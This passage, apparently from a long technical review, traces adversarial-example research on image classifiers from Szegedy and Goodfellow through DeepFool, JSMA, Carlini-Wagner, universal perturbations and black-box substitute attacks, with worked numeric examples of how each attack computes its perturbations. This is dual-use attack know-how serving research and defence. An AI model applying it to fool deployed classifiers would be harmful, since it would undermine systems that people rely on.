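| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Some of the apparent transfer disappears once the first row is taken into account. The strongly decayed classifier got 21.1% of the images made for the 100-100 network wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so the attack did not raise its error rate. The images made for the medium and strongly decayed classifiers caused the highest error rates, but they were also changed the most. These differences in size make the rows hard to compare, though size alone cannot explain the high rates, since random noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused no errors in the two networks with hidden layers.

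The comparison between the 100-100 and 200-200 networks is the cleanest because neither made errors on the unaltered images. The 200-200 network misclassified 6.6% of the adversarial examples made for the 100-100 network, and the 100-100 network misclassified 20.3% of those made for the 200-200 network. This is clear evidence that the networks share some weaknesses, although most examples made for one did not transfer to the other.

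All six models had learned from the same images, so they might have picked up the same chance features of the training set. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained network A (100-100) and network B (hidden layers of 123 and 456 units) on the first half, and network C (100-100) on the second. This time they altered test images. Each network misclassified about 2% of these before alteration. They also enlarged each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction. The paper calls this a magnification of 40%, but an increase from 0.06 to 0.1 is about 67%.

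| Made for | Shown to | Training images | Errors, smallest change | Errors, enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |

Random noise of the same size produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.8%. The smallest adversarial changes therefore transferred between networks trained on different halves of the data only slightly more often than the networks erred anyway. Enlarged changes transferred much more often, because enlarging them added the kind of safety margin that Biggio and colleagues had built into their attack.

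The enlarged changes show that memorised training images cannot be the whole explanation, because A and C shared no training images. But both halves came from MNIST, so the experiment cannot rule out peculiarities of that dataset. The paper gives no transfer rates for AlexNet or any other convolutional network, the type most later research attacked.

### The first training on adversarial examples

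If several models misclassify the same adversarial examples, training on those examples might teach a network something general about digits. Szegedy and colleagues compared this approach to hard-negative mining, a computer vision method that finds the examples a model gets wrong and gives them more weight in the next round of training.

Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training data and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made against the current network. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, trained this way, reached a test error below 1.2%. Networks of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

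On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the advantage over weight decay is at least 40 images, and the advantage over dropout is about 10, which could easily be due to chance.

Szegedy and colleagues saw no improvement when they trained on altered images alone. They had to perturb the outputs of each layer, keep a separate pool of these for each layer, and use them to train the layers above. The pools for the higher layers seemed to help the most. Later adversarial training usually perturbs only the input.

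These error rates are for ordinary digits, and the paper does not report whether the trained network was any harder to attack. Shalizi suspected that the training might just be "shifting around the adversarial examples". Goodfellow and colleagues called the method impractical because it required running the slow L-BFGS search repeatedly during training.

### How far a small change can grow

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a cause in the weights. A small change to the image could grow as it passes from layer to layer, until it is large enough to alter the answer. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures the greatest possible growth. It is the smallest number L for which

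‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖r‖₂

holds for every input x and every change r, where φ(x) is the function's output.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, L is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The other common operations in AlexNet, such as replacing negative values with zero or keeping only the largest value in a group, never increase the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the layers' values of L therefore gives an upper bound on L for the whole network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, believe this was the first such bound for a neural network.

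The paper lists bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of all eight bounds is about 793,000.

A low bound guarantees that small changes to the image cannot alter the answer. If the correct class scores 10 points above the next highest, the list of scores has to move by at least 10/√2, or 7.07, in L2 for another class to catch up. If L were 1, no change to the image with an L2 norm below 7.07 could alter the answer. With L at 793,000, the guarantee covers only changes below about 0.000009, hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the ones that fooled AlexNet.

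Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that a high bound on the Lipschitz constant L does not prove that a network has adversarial examples. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by ten makes L ten times as large, but every image keeps its label. Shalizi objects that L describes the worst point anywhere in the space of inputs, which may be far from any real photograph.

The product can also be far higher than the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux proved that calculating the constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no efficient method is likely to exist. They could estimate it with a fine search for tiny networks with two inputs. The product was 33 compared with an estimate of 6.6 for four layers, and 19,248 compared with 17.1 for ten layers.

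Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar gap in a version of AlexNet with different weights. The product for its five convolutional layers was about 2,510, but the greatest stretching they calculated in the immediate neighbourhood of any of 500 real images was 1.44. The network's stretching could reach the product only if each layer received the input it stretches the most, which the layer before may be unable to produce. Replacing negative values with zero and keeping only the largest value in each group also tend to shrink distances.

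Even so, the direction of greatest stretching was useful to an attacker. When Zou and colleagues moved 50 images along it, AlexNet's classification changed after a shift of roughly 1% of the image's L2 norm, and most random directions were less effective. This fits the idea that adversarial changes grow inside the network. That growth does not explain why the changes transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues did not claim that it did.

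Szegedy and colleagues suggested adding a term to the training loss that penalises high Lipschitz bounds on the layers. Researchers later used bounds of this kind to certify robustness. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, used tighter bounds that hold only near a given image to guarantee a minimum size for any successful attack on AlexNet.

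### Like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues end the paper by asking how a network can do well on new images when almost every one of them has a misclassified image very close to it. As a possible explanation, they suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but dense, "much like the rational numbers". Every point on the number line has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet a point chosen at random has zero probability of being one. Similarly, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, even though there was one close to nearly every test image. They admitted that they did not know how common adversarial examples are.

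Taken literally, Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with the rational numbers conflicts with their own Lipschitz bound. Because the bound is finite, a correctly classified image whose top score has a clear lead is surrounded by a region, however tiny, in which every image gets the same label, so adversarial examples cannot come arbitrarily close to it. An adversarial example with a clear lead for the wrong label is surrounded by such a region too. A rational number has no such region, because there are irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

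The regions around adversarial examples are fairly large, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014. Tabacof and Valle tested this by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. Moving all of the images out of the wrong class took considerably stronger noise than the perturbation that had put them there. The correctly classified originals were much more robust to noise, especially on ImageNet. Both sets of experiments are consistent with the looser half of the conjecture, that random sampling seldom finds an adversarial example although one lies near almost every image.

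## The 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues: a fast attack and adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had a slow attack and no explanation for why its results transferred between models. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a faster attack and an explanation. They argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity combined with overfitting. If a network is close to linear, one gradient is enough to find a harmful change, which makes the attack fast enough to run at every step of training.

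### How tiny changes add up

The score of a linear classifier is the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation η changes this score by w·η = w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. No single term can then exceed ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that limit by raising the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε. In symbols, with sign(w) equal to +1 for positive weights and −1 for negative ones,

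η = ε sign(w), and w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight. (The published paper leaves ε out of the formula for η, but the result needs it.) The largest change to any one input stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

The table compares an MNIST digit with a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with ε and m both set to 0.01. The last row gives the typical effect when each input moves up or down by ε at random and all weights have the same absolute value. Most of the terms then cancel, leaving a total of only about εm√n.

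| | MNIST digit | Colour photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs, n | 784 | 150,528 |
| Change in score, aligned with the weights | 0.078 | 15.1 |
| Typical change in score, random signs | 0.0028 | 0.039 |

In a two-class model that converts the score s to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), raising s by 0.078 moves a probability of 50% to 52%, while raising it by 15.1 can move a probability from below 0.1% to above 99.9%. For the photograph, the aligned change has 388 times the effect of a typical random one, although it moves no pixel value any further. This is why a model can classify a picture correctly despite heavy noise but misclassify it after a change too small to see.

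Andrej Karpathy's 2015 blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* shows the effect with only ten inputs. Every weight in the example is 1 or −1, and the score starts at −3, a probability of about 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score adds 5 to it, and the probability rises to 88%.

Spammers faced the same kind of sum but wanted to add as few words as possible, so they chose the most helpful ones. An L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, so the attacker changes all of them. Only the sign of each weight then affects the choice of perturbation.

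The comparison in the table assumes that the average weight stays the same as the number of inputs grows, but training doesn't guarantee this. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tests the effect of dimension more directly by using the same images at several resolutions, and reports that dimension contributes to adversarial examples.

Smaller weights make a linear classifier harder to fool but less accurate. Karpathy trained linear classifiers on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. His most accurate one labelled 3.0% of images correctly. A version with a heavier penalty on large weights resisted attack better but labelled only 1.6% correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same trade-off on MNIST with very heavy weight decay.

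### From the linear argument to FGSM

A deep network is nonlinear, but engineers build much of it from linear parts because those are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for instance, replaces negative values with zero and passes positive values through unchanged. A maxout unit, the kind used in most of the paper's experiments, calculates several weighted sums and keeps the largest. Even networks whose units follow an S-shaped curve usually work best when most units stay on its steep, nearly straight part. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore guessed that an attack designed for a linear model would also work against a deep network.

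Let J(x) be the loss for an image x with its correct label, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation η, the loss is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ

This is the same sum as before, with slopes in place of weights. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the perturbation that makes it largest is

η = ε sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). That formula is the whole of the fast gradient sign method. It takes one pass through the network to calculate the loss and one pass back to calculate the gradient. The L-BFGS attack needed a long search for every image.

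Take an invented logistic regression model, the two-class linear classifier described above, with three inputs. Its weights are (3, −2, 1), and it adds a constant of −0.5 to the weighted sum. The input is (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and belongs to class 1. One step of FGSM with ε = 0.1 goes as follows:

1. The score is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.4. The model gives class 1 a probability of 59.9%, which is correct, and the loss is 0.513.
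2. For class 1, the gradient of the loss is the list of weights multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong class, 0.401. That gives (−1.20, 0.80, −0.40).
3. The signs are (−1, +1, −1), so the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) and the new input is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).
4. The new score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2. The probability of class 1 falls to 45.0%, the model gives the wrong answer, and the loss is 0.798.

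The straight-line approximation predicted a loss of 0.754, slightly too low because the loss curves upwards. FGSM still found the best possible perturbation, as it does for any logistic regression model. The loss for class 1 always rises as the score falls, and each input contributes to the score separately, so no change within the budget can lower the score by more than 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. In a deep network the slopes may change as the input changes, so a better perturbation may exist.

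With the same numbers, the smallest budget that works is about ε = 0.067, because the score has to fall by 0.4 to reach the model's threshold and falls by 6 for each unit of ε. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) doubles the smallest change in its version of the argument, which reverses the score's sign but keeps its size.

### How often one step was enough

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% at ε = 0.25. The table gives their results for models with ten classes. The softmax classifier is the linear model, and it computes a weighted sum for each class. Confidence is the average probability that a model gave to its wrong answers.

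| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are much larger than the one used for the panda image. The MNIST budget is far above the precision of the images, so Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by the fact that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget cannot be compared directly with the 8/255 used in later papers, because preprocessing had changed the scale of the pixel values.

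Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that the networks are nearly linear. This is reasonable evidence, because a single step in a fixed direction would often miss if the loss bent sharply along the way. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) similarly argues that rival theories based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why FGSM finds them so easily. Still, a successful step shows only that the loss is high where the step ends, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

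Goodfellow and colleagues also drew evidence from images of random noise. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so a linear model should be most confident about inputs unlike anything it has seen. They fed 10,000 noise images to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 50%. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The softmax classifier made errors on 59.8%, and a network of RBF units, which respond only near particular points, made none. The RBF result fits the theory well, but the other two fit it less neatly because the softmax classifier, which is truly linear, made fewer errors than the deep maxout network.

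### Training for a lower test error

Goodfellow and colleagues put accuracy on ordinary inputs ahead of resistance to attack. The result they reported in their abstract was a lower error rate on ordinary digits. In his post on misconceptions, Goodfellow's first answer to people who thought adversarial examples did not matter was that training on them improves accuracy on normal inputs.

The training loss is a weighted average of the loss on an image and the loss on its FGSM version:

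J̃(x) = αJ(x) + (1 − α)J(x + ε sign(g))

Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout. This was their initial guess, and it worked well enough that they did not try other values. For the three-input model, the combined loss is (0.513 + 0.798)/2, or 0.656. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower this loss and calculates a new perturbation the next time it uses the image. The altered image keeps the original's label.

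In logistic regression, the worst-case loss has a formula of its own. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and b is the constant that the model adds, the loss under attack is

ln(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w·x + b)))

For the three-input model this is ln(1 + exp(0.6 − 0.4)), or 0.798, as in step 4. (The paper multiplies the ε term by y as well, which is correct for the class +1 but would make an attack on the class −1 lower the loss.)

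The ε term resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the summed absolute weights to the loss, but in the ε term the sum is inside the logarithm, so it has almost no effect once the model is confident enough. If the score in the example were 10, the loss under attack would be about 0.00008. Ordinary weight decay keeps shrinking the weights however confident the model is. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left more than 5% errors on the training images, and smaller coefficients did not improve the test error, whereas adversarial training worked with ε = 0.25.

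The first network they trained this way had 240 units per layer and already used dropout. Adversarial training lowered its error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. The difference is ten of the 10,000 digits in the test set and could be due to chance.

They then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted somewhat and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error on the validation images (a set held back to decide when to stop) levelled off, but its error on adversarial versions of those images kept falling, so they used the adversarial error to choose the length of training. Four of the five final runs had an error rate of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%.

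That average was the best result reported for networks that get no information about which pixels are neighbours. However, an earlier method had reached 0.79%, and Goodfellow and colleagues call the two results statistically indistinguishable. The gain over their own larger network is more convincing, at about 36 digits, but part of it only offsets the harm done by the extra size. The gain over the original 240-unit network is 16 digits.

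Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that studying adversarial examples had improved supervised learning "temporarily", and that the strongest defences since then tended to lower accuracy on clean images.

Goodfellow and colleagues usually perturbed only the input during training, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had perturbed the outputs of hidden layers. The earlier network used sigmoid units, whose outputs cannot exceed a fixed limit. Maxout units have no such limit, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks with unbounded units made their hidden values very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

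Given the 2013 experiments, FGSM training is more accurately called the first practical adversarial training method, though *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls it the first.

### Resistance to attack, and what failed to provide it

Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, the error rate fell from 89.4% for an ordinary maxout network to 17.9% for the adversarially trained one. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so low confidence would not have been a reliable warning.

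Goodfellow and colleagues also tested each network on adversarial examples made for the other. Those made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, and those made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, more often than the 17.9% from attacking it directly. An attacker with full knowledge could use either set, so the adversarially trained network's true error rate at this budget was at least 19.6%, and FGSM was no longer finding the most harmful changes. Goodfellow later acknowledged that attacks using more computation could break the model.

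The paper also tests several simpler remedies that many researchers would have expected to work. The table gives each model's error rate on MNIST under FGSM at ε = 0.25. The attack on the group of twelve networks targeted all of them together.

| Model | Error rate | Confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Trained with every pixel moved up or down by ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
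| Trained with random noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarially trained maxout network | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on random noise hardly helped because positive and negative terms cancel (see the first table of this section), so a noisy image is rarely harder to classify than a clean one. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search through all the noisy versions of an image for those that are hard for the model to classify.

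The twelve networks differed only in their random choices during training, such as the starting weights. Averaging them did not remove adversarial examples, and examples made for just one of the twelve still fooled the average 87.9% of the time. This suggests that adversarial examples do not come from the quirks of single networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the generative model to test whether a model that learns what digits look like, as well as how to tell them apart, would recognise altered digits as odd. The MP-DBM, a type of network called a Boltzmann machine, misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but nearly all the adversarial ones. They note that other kinds of generative training might still help.

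The RBF network made many mistakes, but its confidence in them was only 1.2%, compared with an average of 60.6% on ordinary digits. A figure that low is possible only if the ten outputs do not have to add up to 100%. The error rate may understate the network's vulnerability, because FGSM assumes a nearly linear model and may miss changes that a longer search would find. Biggio and colleagues had already evaded RBF classifiers of PDF files with a many-step attack.

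RBF units were not a practical defence. A unit that responds only near one point does not recognise a digit that has shifted or changed shape, so such networks generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with RBF and similar units, but every one that resisted attack also had a high error rate on its training images. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb".

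Goodfellow and colleagues still thought deep networks could resist adversarial examples. A linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot stay constant around each training image and still differ between images. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around each image. Ordinary training does not push a network towards such a function, so they argued for including adversarial examples in the training loss.

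### From linearity to transfer

On the linear view, the direction of a perturbation matters most, so any perturbation that points broadly along the gradient raises the loss, and once it is large enough to change the answer, a larger one usually works too. This would explain why two networks share adversarial examples, which would be odd if the examples were scattered like the rational numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture of an 8 steadily along its FGSM direction and found that the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε. They also added perturbations calculated for one digit to another digit, which still produced an error rate of 47.2% on the ordinary maxout network, with an average confidence of 93.0%.

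A second model whose gradient points in partly the same direction will therefore also fail if the change is large enough. This explains why, in the 2013 experiments, the smallest successful changes rarely transferred to other models but enlarged ones often did.

Goodfellow and colleagues needed a further hypothesis to explain why different models also tend to choose the same wrong class. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier has similar weights whichever part of the data it learns from. Goodfellow later illustrated the second claim with two logistic regression models, trained on different sets of 3s and 7s, whose weights look much alike.

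To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier, which is linear, and a shallow RBF network, which is not. On the examples that the maxout network misclassified, the softmax classifier assigned the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When each comparison with the maxout network was limited to examples that both models misclassified, the softmax classifier assigned the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

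The 30-percentage-point difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But two models that spread their mistakes evenly over the nine wrong digits would agree only 11% of the time, so the RBF network's 54.3% also needs explaining. It agreed with the softmax classifier about as often (53.6%), and Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network must have "a strong linear component" too. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with this test, because they count high agreement as a sign of linearity even in a model they chose for being nonlinear. A simpler possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so any competent classifier that misreads a 4 is likely to call it a 9. The paper does not report how often the models agree on ordinary digits that both get wrong, which would have been a useful comparison.

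Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that transfer. Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) nevertheless describes the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted", and argues against it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

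## New kinds of attack, 2015 to 2020

FGSM finds a harmful change quickly, but not necessarily the smallest one. It also needs the model's gradients, a new calculation for every image, and a way to feed exact pixel values to the network. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers eliminated each of these requirements with new attacks.

### The nearest boundary

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) wanted to measure a network's robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest one that the network labels differently. An attack that changes an image more than necessary makes the network look more robust than it is, so they needed a method that was accurate as well as fast.

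For a linear classifier with two classes, the inputs with a score of exactly zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary. The shortest way there runs at a right angle to the surface, in the direction of the weights:

r = −(f(x)/‖w‖₂²) w

Here f(x) is the score. The three-input model used earlier to explain FGSM has weights (3, −2, 1), a constant of −0.5 and the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2). One step of DeepFool goes as follows:

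1. The score is 0.4, and ‖w‖₂² is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14.
2. The perturbation is −0.4/14 times the weights, or (−0.086, 0.057, −0.029).
3. The new input is (0.414, 0.457, 0.171), which has a score of 0 and lies on the boundary.
4. DeepFool multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary, and the score becomes −0.008.

DeepFool's perturbation in step 2 has an L2 norm of 0.107, compared with 0.115 for the smallest FGSM perturbation that reaches the boundary. FGSM does better in L-infinity, the norm for which Goodfellow and colleagues designed it, because it moves every input by 0.067, while DeepFool moves one input by 0.086.

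The boundary of a deep network is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step above and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it first estimates which boundary is nearest by dividing each competing class's gap in score by the L2 norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients. A class with a gap of 2 and a norm of 10 is 0.2 away, closer than one with a gap of 1 and a norm of 2, which is 0.5 away. The procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest change that alters the label.

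On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm and took 1.1 seconds each to compute. Changes from the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds, while FGSM's averaged 12% and took 0.18 seconds. On GoogLeNet the difference was proportionally larger, with averages of 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured FGSM's changes in L2 and used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

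### The fewest pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced a targeted attack designed to change as few pixels as possible. The attack calculates how much brightening each pixel would change the network's output for each class. These rates of change form the Jacobian matrix, so the method became known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).

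Let a be the slope for the target class and b the sum of the slopes for all other classes. A pixel is useful if a is positive and b is negative, and its saliency is then a × |b|. Otherwise its saliency is zero. Few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs that meet them when their values are added. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one condition, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a saliency of 26.55.

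The paper describes the outputs as probabilities, but these numbers are possible only for logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities in its last step. Probabilities add up to 1, so a and b would have to cancel exactly. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the field, also takes the original attack to use logits.

On MNIST, JSMA produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784. It sets the selected pixels to an extreme value, so the changes are easy to see. It also scales badly because it compares pairs of values at each step, and an ImageNet picture with 268,203 values has about 36 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted the attack as failing on every ImageNet picture.

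In 2017, Su and colleagues took the idea to its limit with an attack that changes one pixel. The attack usually finds the pixel and its new colour by differential evolution, which maintains a set of candidates, combines them into new candidates and keeps the better ones. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies of such attacks in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*. They write that one pixel can "reliably" cause confident mistakes, but criticise the studies for relying on small benchmarks and inconsistent measures. One pixel makes up a larger share of a low-resolution image, so success on small images is weak evidence about large ones.

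### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues and compared different versions of each of its parts. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′)

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and c a constant. The loss f is

f(x′) = max(Z_other − Z_target, −κ)

Z_target is the logit of the target class, and Z_other is the highest logit of any other class. Suppose the logits are 6 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", and the target is "dog". The loss is Z_other − Z_target, or 6 − 2 = 4. With κ = 0, the loss falls to zero when the logit for "dog" equals the logit for "cat", and the search then only has to reduce the distance. With κ = 5, the search continues to raise "dog" relative to "cat" until it leads by 5, which gives a larger change that is more likely to transfer to another model.

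Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner found that its slope averaged about one millionth near the original image, where the network is confident, and about one half near the decision boundary. A weight c large enough to get the search moving therefore makes the distance term almost irrelevant later. Logits change at a nearly constant rate along the way, so a single c can work throughout. In their MNIST test with randomly chosen targets, both losses always produced successful attacks, but the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit loss.

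Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Cutting off values outside this range can leave the search stuck or confuse optimisers that remember earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead replaced each pixel value with a new variable w:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ cannot leave the permitted range. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. Using the new variable mattered less than the choice of loss. Returning out-of-range values to the range after each step gave an average change of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 for the new variable.

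Carlini and Wagner, like Tabacof and Valle, looked for the smallest value of the constant c that made the attack succeed. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1. In their comparison, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each.

Carlini and Wagner built two other attacks on the same basis. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least and repeats until the attack fails. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold. Penalising only the largest change made the search alternate between two pixels without progress.

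The table compares average changes with those of earlier attacks. The iterative gradient sign attack takes many small FGSM steps and is similar to PGD.

| Norm | Target class | Earlier attack | MNIST, earlier / new | CIFAR-10, earlier / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | random | JSMA on logits | 56 / 16 | 58 / 13 |
| L2 | easiest | DeepFool | 2.11 / 1.36 | 0.85 / 0.17 |
| L-infinity | random | iterative gradient sign | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.014 / 0.013 |

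With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign needed an L∞ distortion of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, although they describe their attacks as never worse than earlier ones. On ImageNet, their L0 attack changed an average of 48 pixels to get any wrong label, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class.

### One change for many images

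Goodfellow and colleagues had found that a perturbation calculated for one digit often fooled a network when they added it to another. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would fool a network on most photographs.

Their algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of images. For each image whose label the current perturbation doesn't change, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would change the label, adds it to the perturbation and shrinks the result to fit the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until the perturbation fools a chosen share of the images.

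Perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity limit of 10 out of 255, also worked on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. The table gives the share of these validation images whose predicted label changed.

| Network attacked | Perturbation made for it | Perturbation made for VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
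| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

These fooling rates count every change of label, including changes to images that the network had already misclassified, so they are not the same as error rates. The difference is not trivial, because GoogLeNet misclassifies about 31% of unaltered ImageNet images.

The last column is more worrying for security because an attacker who has prepared a perturbation on one network can add it to new images without further calculation and, in these tests, change more than half of another network's labels. A perturbation prepared from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports a fooling rate of 56% from only 16 images. Its method looks for the direction that a hidden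 layer stretches most across those images, and so exploits the stretching that Szegedy and colleagues had measured with the Lipschitz constant. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a method by Mopuri and colleagues that needs no images at all.

Networks assigned most images altered by a universal perturbation to a few "dominant" classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images. They also trained VGG-F further on images altered by ten universal perturbations. A new perturbation made for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%.

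### Training a substitute

Biggio and colleagues had attacked PDF detectors through a surrogate model, but their attacker first had to collect files like those in the training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, needed only a few starting images and generated the rest. They queried the target model with these images, trained a surrogate network on its outputs, and attacked the surrogate with FGSM.

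The attack begins with a small set S, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit. The attacker then repeats three steps:

1. Send every new image in S to the target model and record its label.
2. Train the substitute on S with these labels.
3. For each image x in S, add a new image x + λ sign(g), where g is the slope of the substitute's output for the recorded label.

The third step moves images in directions the substitute is sensitive to, where the target's labels are most informative. Each repetition doubles the training set S. Images of random noise did not work, probably because they look nothing like digits.

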